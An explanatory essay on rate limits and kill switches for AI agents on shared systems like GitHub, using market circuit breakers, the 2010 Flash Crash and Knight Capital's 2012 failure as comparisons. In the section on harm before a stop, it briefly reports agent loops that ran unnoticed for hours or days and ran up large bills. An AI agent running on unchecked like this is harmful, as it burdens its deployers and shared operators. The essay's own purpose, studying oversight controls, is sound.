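# Speed Limits for AI Agents on Shared Infrastructure: What Trading Halts, Kill Switches and Speed Bumps Teach

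## How faster users overload a system built for people

GitHub is a website where programmers store source code, keep a record of each change and combine their work with other people's. A programmer typically finishes a change, checks it, saves it as a "commit" and uploads it. AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, tend to commit more often. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, quotes the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza: "An agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action." In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor announced that a fleet of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" during a week without human help, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor's own account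 of the project, the fleet peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. A programmer who commits ten times a day would need a hundred working days to make that many.

Cursor ran the fleet on one large machine of its own, so GitHub's servers may not have had to handle that peak, though the project's GitHub repository holds nearly 30,000 commits. One fleet at Cursor's peak rate would make 24,000 commits in a day. *Still Committing Like Crazy*, an early post on GitHub's blog, gives 109,290 commits for the entire site on one busy Tuesday.

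A shared system is a service that many independent parties depend on and none controls alone. Examples include GitHub, stock exchanges and package registries, which are public stores of reusable code. The operator of a shared system has to decide how many machines to buy, how many staff to hire and what each user may do. Most operators of digital systems made those decisions with human users in mind. Where those decisions no longer work, an operator can add capacity or impose a throttle, which here means any rule that caps or slows what a user may do.

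### Why agents are fast

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as publishing code or calling an API (an interface for requesting data or actions from another program). The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* relays a description from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, checks its work and repeats if needed. The loop ends at a stop condition. If a command fails, the agent usually tries another, so an error that would lead a programmer to ask a colleague may produce several more requests within a minute.

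An agent doesn't break for lunch or meetings, and it starts each step as soon as the previous one finishes. Smith points out that when an agent is waiting for an upload to finish, its speed depends on the infrastructure rather than the model. A faster code host may therefore receive more work from the same agents, which makes capacity harder to plan than it was for people, whose typing speed didn't depend on the servers.

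Deployers can also run many copies of an agent. Cursor told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak of its week-long run, although Lin puts the peak of most runs at several hundred. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs a public store of code-editor extensions called the Open VSX Registry, estimates in *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* that one programmer directing dozens of agents can equal the load of twenty or more traditional users. That estimate is a rule of thumb from a post explaining why the foundation was tightening its limits. Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog also saw agents add heavy load. In *20× the CI traffic without getting slower*, Thompson and Esponda attribute a roughly tenfold rise in the company's code-fetching traffic to coding agents, which made requests far more often than its most active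 programmers could.

Agents also work at weekends. In the week that GitHub's early post covers, uploads to the site fell from 83,922 on Tuesday to 35,405 on Saturday, so operators could do maintenance and reviewers could catch up. A chart in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, from 2026, still shows weekly dips in the number of automated jobs that GitHub runs for its users, presumably because people start most agents and still take weekends off. But a fleet of agents that runs unattended all week doesn't slow down on Saturday, so operators and reviewers lose that time.

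Such speed can break a shared system in four ways. Demand can exceed what the machines can process. Even when the machines can keep up, work can arrive faster than human reviewers can check it. Wrong actions can pile up before anyone can stop them. And many actors can react the same way at the same time.

### More work than machines or reviewers can handle

On 17 August 2026, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, causing an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. GitHub called it fundamentally a capacity failure. Monthly commits had doubled since April. A single user action can put load on many parts of the system. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, lists a dozen that one pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project) can touch, including storage, search,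 notifications and databases. A delay in one part holds up the others.

Adding machines sometimes does little to relieve an overloaded system. Datadog's engineers added servers and moved to larger ones, but each time the system improved for only a week or two before degrading again. Every server held a full copy of the code, so an extra server could answer more reads, but every write then had to reach one more copy. GitHub's existing storage has the same limitation, since it keeps five copies of each project by default and an upload is only as fast as the slowest copy. Agents increase both reads and writes, so engineers who speed up one can slow down the other.

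Human review is harder still to expand. R&D World reports second-hand that, according to the chief information officer of a large insurer, the company's weekly output of new code had risen from about 150,000 lines to about 800,000, and code review was breaking. The number of qualified reviewers had presumably not grown as fast.

How long a submission waits depends on how close the reviewer is to full capacity, and the dependence is much steeper than most people expect. Let λ be the average number of items that arrive per day and μ the average number that the reviewer can clear. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time an item spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

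1 / (μ − λ)

as long as λ is smaller than μ. Take a reviewer who can clear 40 items a day:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | a quarter of a day | 9 |
| 39 | 97.5% | one day | 39 |
| 44 | 110% | no stable average | grows by about 4 a day |

Adding three items a day, an increase of about 8%, makes the average wait four times as long. With another five a day, the queue keeps growing. After thirty working days, about 120 items are ahead of the next submission, which is three full days' work. The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays (36 × ¼ = 9).

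The increase is steep because a reviewer cannot save idle time for later. If nothing happens to arrive on Monday morning, those hours are lost, and if twelve items arrive together that afternoon, the reviewer has to clear the backlog with whatever spare capacity remains. That spare capacity is four items a day when 36 arrive daily, but only one when 39 do.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that one reviewer takes items one at a time, and that review times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The result is a long-run average, which a queue at 97.5% of capacity takes months to approach. Several of these assumptions fit agents poorly. A fleet tends to deliver work in bursts, which make waits longer than the formula predicts. The reviewer's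 rate is not fixed either, since a tired person facing a long queue can clear 60 items a day by reading them less carefully, which keeps the queue under control but lets errors through.

The same arithmetic applies to a server, over seconds instead of days, and to a reviewer that is itself a program. Cursor at first required all finished work from its agents to pass through one agent, the "integrator". Lin reports that with hundreds of workers the integrator quickly became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. The team accepted a small, steady rate of errors for later agents to repair. That was reasonable for an experimental browser that Cursor did not intend for outside use. Maintainers of a project that thousands of strangers install would find it harder to justify, because the errors would affect people who had no say in the decision.

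### Harm before a stop

Some actions do damage that a longer queue would have prevented. An agent with a wrong instruction may delete files, send messages or spend money, and it continues until its task ends or someone intervenes. A rough estimate of the damage is

harm before a stop ≈ actions per second × time to stop × loss per action

where the time to stop runs from the first harmful action until the run halts. It includes the time to notice, the time to decide and the time to act.

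If one person makes a wrong change every minute and a colleague stops them after ten minutes, they will have made 10 wrong changes. If 100 agents each take one wrong action per second and someone stops them after the same ten minutes, they will have taken 60,000 (100 agents × 600 seconds). Limiting the agents to 10 wrong actions would require stopping them within a tenth of a second, which is too fast for any procedure that involves a person.

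One action per second is fast for an agent that has to reason between steps. Cursor's fleet took about 10 million actions in its week, or 16 to 17 per second. If 2,000 agents were running throughout, each would have averaged about one action every two minutes. At its measured rate, the fleet would still take nearly 10,000 actions in ten minutes.

How long a runaway agent goes unstopped can matter as much as how fast it runs. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on limiting agent loops describes two cases from 2025. In one, a recursive loop in Claude Code cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. In the other, four agents ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and nobody noticed until the invoice arrived. The second loop spent under $200 an hour, compared with at least $3,200 for the first, but its total cost was near the top of the first loop's range.

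Noticing a problem is often the longest part of responding to it. On 23 April 2026, a defect in GitHub's system for merging changes began silently undoing earlier work in some projects. Brightmoor (2026) notes that GitHub took three and a half hours to detect the problem, and learned of it from customers' reports. Agents did not cause the defect, and Brightmoor calls it a gap in monitoring rather than a problem of load. But a well-staffed operator can realistically take three and a half hours to notice a wrong action that produces no error message. In that time, the hundred agents described above could take 1.26 million actions.

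The formula assumes that every action does the same amount of harm, independent of the others. Real losses can level off, since an agent can delete a given database only once, or compound, as when other people install a malicious package and their systems spread it further. If someone can easily reverse an action, the loss per action may be close to zero, and then speed hardly matters. The formula is most useful for showing what a control can change. A cap on requests lowers the rate of actions, a faster off switch shortens the time they continue, and limits on what a single action may do, such as a maximum payment, reduce the loss per action.

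### Many programs reacting alike

Operators of large systems rely on users sending requests at different times. If 10,000 programs each send one request at a random moment within a minute, the server receives about 167 requests a second. If the same event prompts them all to send in the same second, the server receives 10,000 in that second and may fail, even though the total number of requests is the same.

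Engineers call such a crowd a thundering herd. At Datadog, an upload to a busy project would set one off because automated jobs all fetched the same new code. A retry storm is the more dangerous form, in which programs repeat their failed requests and so add load to a system that is already strained. If every request fails and each program tries three more times, traffic quadruples just when capacity is lowest. Something similar prolonged the outage of 17 August. Errors in the services behind Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, triggered a retry loop in the software calling them, and staff had to suppress the loop before they could safely restore traffic.

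Ordinary software has long behaved this way, so the retry loop is not evidence about AI in particular. Agents may make the pattern more common because a fleet often consists of copies of one model with similar instructions. Lin observed that a major problem in Cursor's fleet tended to recur across many agents. At one point many were running the same file-restoring command at once. When the team required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stall the whole system, because agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. A limit on each agent separately would not have caught this, because each was doing something sensible for a lone programmer and none was doing anything excessive.

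### Why financial markets are the comparison

Financial markets have the longest public record of automation outpacing people. Trading firms replaced human traders with algorithms over several decades, and regulators and economists studied the failures, especially after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Exchanges have since used several kinds of throttle long enough for researchers to measure their effects. No code host or package registry has a comparable history with agents.

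A few market terms recur below. An exchange is a marketplace where participants trade shares or other contracts under common rules. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, often with a limit on the price. The order book is the exchange's list of unmatched orders. A broker is a firm that sends customers' orders to the exchange. A market maker is a trader who keeps offers to buy and to sell in the book at the same time and hopes to earn the difference between the two prices. Liquidity is how easily people can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much.

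Liquidity on an exchange is roughly like spare capacity on a server, except that its suppliers can withdraw it. A server under heavy load still has its processors, but frightened market makers can cancel their orders within a fraction of a second, emptying the order book just as others rush to sell.

The comparison is weaker on detection, because an exchange can act automatically when a share's public price suddenly falls. A code host measures traffic and errors, but it has no single number that drops when 500 plausible but subtly wrong changes enter its projects overnight.

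## Trading halts after the 2010 Flash Crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady investigated the crash. According to Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020), the commission's 1988 report was the first to recommend circuit breakers, the usual market name for trading halts that start when prices have moved far enough. Frightened investors had sold faster than potential buyers could respond. A pause would give those buyers time to learn why prices were falling, arrange money and send in orders.

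US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988 but hardly used them. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* counts only one use before 2020, on 27 October 1997. That halt happened largely because the exchanges had set the threshold in points. In 1988 it was 250 points, about 12% of the Dow. They later raised it to 350, but the Dow rose faster, and by October 1997 a 350-point fall was less than 5% but still stopped trading for half an hour. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. Any fixed cap on something that grows, such as requests to a server, will go out of date in the same way.

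### 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders tend to react there first, and share prices in New York follow. Investors were already nervous that day about bad economic news from Europe, and the number of buy orders had been declining.

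Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint account that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

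Setting the program to sell 9% of the volume does not limit its sales if volume can rise without new buyers. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute. The program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts at first, then began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the selling program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the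 order book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the CME, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a stated level. In a thin market, each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and trigger another. Stop Logic checked for these chains and stopped matching orders if one was about to move the E-mini more than 6 index points (a little over half a percent) in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to climb.

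Individual shares kept falling. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, so that a person could check whether the data were right and the risk was bearable. Some came back with worse prices and some stayed out. For many shares, the only remaining bids were "stub quotes", offers to buy at about a cent that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, relay the best-known case, in which the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent trade came more than three minutes after the Chicago pause had ended. The pause had not helped the shares linked to that market, which traded elsewhere under other rules.

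Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges treated these trades as obvious errors and cancelled them, nearly 21,000 in all according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Trades below the 60% threshold stood, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price could not get the sale cancelled. The market-wide halts, which then began at a 10% fall in the Dow, never triggered. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a blog post by a US stock exchange, describes a consensus afterwards that it would have been better if they had.

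### What caused the crash, and what ended it

CME Group, which owns the CME, immediately disputed the single seller's role. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. More than half of its selling took place while prices were rising again.

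Those percentages offer limited reassurance because they are shares of gross volume, which counts a contract ten times if fast traders pass it along ten times. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with how much the intermediaries were prepared to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade by account for 3 to 6 May, found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, net, on any of the four days. The program sold nearly six times that many in 13 minutes.

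The same records show little sign that the fast traders malfunctioned. Statistically, their buying and selling followed price changes during the crash just as it had on the three days before, whereas the slower market makers' behaviour changed. Because the fast programs were trading as usual, a rule against abnormal behaviour by any one of them would not have been triggered, even though their usual trading did not include absorbing a sale of this size.

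In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the staff report that there was "no one culprit". But in April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders he meant to cancel. His software kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy. In November 2016 he admitted the allegations and agreed to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the software's orders on 6 May 2010 made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book, and it modified them over 81,000 times.

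But Sarao cancelled his orders at 2:40, a couple of minutes before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues, who rebuilt the order book to the millisecond, found little or no relation between imbalances that deep in the book and the price movements that followed. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find their data consistent with the account that a big sale into an unsettled market did. They concede that they cannot rule out an indirect effect, in which other algorithms took his orders as a warning and withdrew. Sarao's admission of what he did does not show how prices would have moved without him, and the CFTC itself alleged only that he contributed to the crash.

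The evidence that the five-second pause caused the recovery is weaker than the pause's reputation suggests. CME Group says the pause let traders bring in badly needed orders, and the timing fits. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed another change at about the same time. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the public later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could make sense of the data again. The pause could still have been necessary for that to happen, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observation preliminary. A single event, with nothing to compare it to, isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

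### The halts in force today

Regulators acted before there was agreement on the cause. From June 2010, a pilot scheme stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The halt began only after trades at the bad price had happened, so one mistyped order could halt trading in a healthy share. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* records that on 31 May 2012 the agency approved a replacement that blocks such trades in advance, along with tighter market-wide halts.

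The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its closing value on the previous day. People's Pundit Daily (2020) printed the index levels that applied on 12 March 2020, after a close of 2,741.38:

| Fall from previous close | Index level on 12 March 2020 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 2,549.48 | 15-minute halt | no halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 2,385.00 | 15-minute halt | no halt |
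| 20% (Level 3) | 2,193.10 | closed for the day | closed for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can occur only once a day. If the index recovers after a 7% halt and then drops past the 7% threshold again, trading continues unless the decline reaches 13%. The rule halts shares, options and futures together, which addresses the lack of coordination between Chicago and New York that hurt Accenture's shareholders.

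For individual shares the mechanism is "limit up–limit down". It works as a loop that runs all day for every listed share:

1. Take the average price of trades over the past five minutes as the reference price, and update it whenever that average has moved by at least 1%.
2. Draw a band around the reference price. For large companies' shares above $3 the band is 5% either way, and for most other shares above $3 it is 10%. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
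3. Refuse any trade outside the band.
4. If the lowest offer to sell has dropped to the bottom of the band and nobody will buy there, or the highest bid has risen to the top and nobody will sell, start a 15-second countdown called a limit state.
5. If the orders at the edge of the band have all traded or gone when the countdown ends, carry on. If not, pause the share for five minutes and reopen it with an auction.

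Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $40, about where Accenture stood before its price collapsed. The band runs from $38 to $42. At 11:00:00 a program starts selling heavily, and within 20 seconds it has used up every buy order at $38 or above. The next buyer is bidding $37.20, but the exchange is not allowed to execute a trade at that price. The unsold shares stay on offer at $38, which starts the countdown.

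If buyers take everything on offer at $38 by 11:00:35, trading never stops. Otherwise the share pauses until 11:05:35. People and programs can send orders in the meantime, and the listing exchange looks for the price at which most of them match. If that price is $38.60, it becomes the new reference price, and the new band runs from $36.67 to $40.53. If the auction cannot match the orders at an acceptable price, the pause continues, and no one can sell for a cent at any stage.

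Because the reference price follows the market, the band limits how fast a price can move, not how far. A share that slides steadily from $40 to $30 over an hour stays within about 3% of its recent average and may never trigger a pause. This is deliberate, because a slow fall gives people time to react. The band also applies to a share regardless of who is trading it, and does not identify or stop the firm behind the orders. A firm whose own software malfunctions, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, therefore requires a different kind of control.

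The exchanges and a brokers' regulator, which together run the scheme, concluded in the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands needed no recalibration. They were assessing their own design, though they have changed the rules more than once when the data showed problems. The larger change since then is the expansion of overnight trading. The SEC has allowed several exchanges to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and in August 2026 it approved bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Exchanges expected these overnight bands to start on 6 December 2026.

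The night-time bands are much cruder. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each share has two reference prices, its official close and its last ordinary sale by 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one and stays fixed overnight. If poor results push the $40 share down to $37 after the close, it can trade overnight between $29.60 and $48. Reaching the edge of the band doesn't trigger a countdown or an automatic pause. The listing exchange may choose to halt the share, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session.

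A five-minute pause works by drawing in buyers, and few may be awake and watching at 2 a.m. The SEC reasons that a share halted at night should reopen in a later session, when more people are likely to be trading. Exchanges will collect data on the first phase before proposing permanent rules.

### 24 August 2015

The price bands performed worst on a Monday morning in August 2015, after Chinese shares slumped. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts. Most affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and whose own shares trade like any company's. SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate that these funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

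Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund gets cheaper than the shares it holds, they buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning they often couldn't tell what the basket was worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of the exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly start. Those safeguards removed price information that the funds' bands depended on. Fund prices fell far below the value of their holdings, hit their bands, paused, reopened and hit them again.

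The delayed openings on the New York Stock Exchange do not explain all of the volatility. A popular fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although its holdings are listed on Nasdaq.

A mistake in how the first reference price was chosen made things worse. If no trade took place in a security's opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. If a fund's holdings were worth $50, but nervous traders initially quoted $30 to buy and $52 to sell, the midpoint would be $41. At that time, bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, but a fund with a normal band of 5% could still trade only within 10% of the midpoint, between $36.90 and $45.10. Traders willing to pay $50 could not do so, and every attempt to reach that price triggered another pause.

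The exchanges' analysis, which the SEC summarises, confirmed that the midpoint often gave a skewed reference price and that most of the halts occurred in securities with no opening trade. From July 2016 the exchanges used the previous day's close for securities that had no opening trade. Automatic throttles on unusual activity carry the same risk, because they need a baseline for what is usual, and that baseline is least reliable just after a disruption, when the throttles are most likely to act.

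### China's four days, and the magnet effect

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index triggered both halts. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

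*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Part of the problem was probably that the thresholds were too close together. Only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the market closes after a further seven. When trading resumed after the pause at 5%, investors knew that a fairly ordinary further drop would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell before it happened.

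A threshold for a trading halt can pull the price towards itself, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled the same market with and without a halt to show how this effect arises even if nobody panics.

The model has two investors who disagree about how well the economy will do. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. This is fairly safe in a market that never closes, because the optimist can sell a little each time prices slip to keep the debt under control. During a halt, the optimist can't sell, and further bad news could wipe out everything they have. So the optimist has to pay off the debt before prices reach the threshold that triggers a halt, by selling shares to the pessimist, who will buy only at a price low enough to match their lower expectations.

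Near the threshold, the pessimist's opinion increasingly sets the price. Bad news that would have moved the price slightly in an open market now moves it more, because it also brings the forced sale closer. Volatility rises and trading surges. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded in an earlier draft that having a halt in place makes the price more likely to reach the trigger.

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how strong the effect of volatility can be. Treat the index as a random walk with no trend. Let d be its distance from the threshold and s the standard deviation of its movement over the rest of the day. The probability that it touches the threshold before the close is

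2Φ(−d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index is down 5%, so that a 7% threshold is 2 points away, and that s is 1.5 points. The probability is about 18%. If fear of the halt raises s by half, to 2.25 points, it becomes about 37%. The true process is not a random walk with constant volatility, least of all in Chen and colleagues' model, but a modest rise in volatility can plainly double the chance of a halt.

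In the model, a trading halt harms investors who trade to share risk but can benefit those who trade on irrational beliefs. The overall effect on welfare depends on which motive matters more, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

There is some evidence for the magnet effect outside models, but it is limited. Chen and colleagues report that their data analysis supports the predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) used high-frequency data from China, where individual shares also have a daily price ceiling. By one measure, the magnet effect of that ceiling grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. This finding rests on a small group of shares that were rising while the market fell, so buyers as well as sellers seem to have hurried to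 trade before a halt.

The effect is also hard to measure. Prices come near a threshold on days of terrible news, when volatility would rise with or without a halt. Separating the effect of the threshold from that of the news requires a credible estimate of how the same day would have gone without a threshold, and there are few such days to learn from.

One proposed remedy is to halt trading when volatility, instead of price, passes a set level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, which derives the magnet effect from a different model, finds that this reduces the side effects. Investors would then have no fixed price to race towards, though they might find it harder to predict halts.

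### March 2020

The US market-wide halts had their first real test during the pandemic. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. According to Sidley's *2020 Hindsight*, prices rebounded slightly after the first halt, then dropped again and closed lower still. The same happened on 12 and 16 March. On 18 March the index recovered somewhat and closed a little over 5% down.

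The halts did little to change where prices ended up, but they were not designed to hold prices up, and studies of trading after the restart are more favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes around the halts with those in a comparison group. Immediately after reopening, prices swung more and the gap between bids and offers widened. But trading volume also rose, and people bought the shares that had fallen hardest, which is roughly what the Brady commission had hoped for. The study concludes that the halts were stabilising on the whole. It also found that exchanges reopened at different times, so for a while traders had prices from some markets and not others, much as in August 2015.

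Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion. They found that after the halts, returns steadied on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, DerivSource reports. The federation's members run the halts, so it is not neutral, but the independent study's finding on buying is consistent with its results. At the SEC's request, the exchanges also set up a working group, whose *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined the four days. The thresholds have stayed at 7, 13 and 20%.

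In an account of his research by MIT Sloan, Hui Chen asked whether so many pauses had been necessary that month, when the economy was going through a fundamental shock. No news justified the fall in May 2010, so prices could recover once buyers had looked at them. In March 2020, businesses were closing across the world, and fifteen minutes of thought could as easily confirm a seller's fears as calm them. The trigger measures only the size of the fall, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

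## Order limits and kill switches for individual trading firms

A trading halt stops everyone from trading a share, including firms that have done nothing wrong. If one firm's software is at fault, blocking only that firm's orders does less damage, especially if they are blocked before reaching the exchange. US brokers were already legally required to check orders before sending them when Knight Capital's software failed on 1 August 2012, and Knight still lost more than $460 million.

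### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, for itself and its customers. The fullest public account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

One of Knight's main systems, SMARS, was an order router. It split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was launching a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

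Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

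The first signs came at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff. It sent 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so more incoming orders activated it.

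In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It was also short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. The trades affected other investors, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

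The published figures fit the formula for harm before a stop:

1,480 trades per second × 2,700 seconds × $115 per trade ≈ $460 million

The formula necessarily gives the right total, because the loss per trade is the total loss divided by the number of trades. But it also gives a rough idea of how much a faster stop would have saved. At this average rate, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The actual losses probably built up less evenly. The pace presumably rose when the other seven servers joined in, and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

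Knight had a limit that might have worked, a $2 million position limit on the account where the stray trades collected. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the router within seconds. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind in heavy trading. Knight also lacked clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

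Knight's compliance department had compared the firm's controls with the SEC's rule the year before and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in what it described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

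### The trading firm's own limits

An order can pass through checks at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange before a trade takes place. The Futures Industry Association's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) describes who should set each check. The association (FIA) is an industry body for the futures and options markets, so its members would have to pay for any stricter rules. The FIA considers the controls proven effective where firms used them, but gives no figures. Good figures would be hard to collect because blocked orders leave no public trace, while regulators publish detailed accounts of the failures.

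The trading firm's own pre-trade limits come first. Each of them misses some kinds of error:

| Limit | When it acts | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | One order is too large | Thousands of small orders |
| Maximum intraday position | Holdings could grow too large | Rapid buying and selling that cancels out |
| Price tolerance | The order's price is too far from a reference price | The wrong quantity at a sensible price |
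| Repeated-execution limit | A strategy has traded a set number of times without a person stepping in | A single enormous order |

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight also had a price limit of 9.5% from the best quoted price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as those 212 had. A repeated-execution limit suits this kind of failure much better. A strategy that reaches the limit is switched off until an authorised person turns it back on. The FIA lets each trading firm set the number, since a market maker may properly trade thousands of times while another strategy should trade once.

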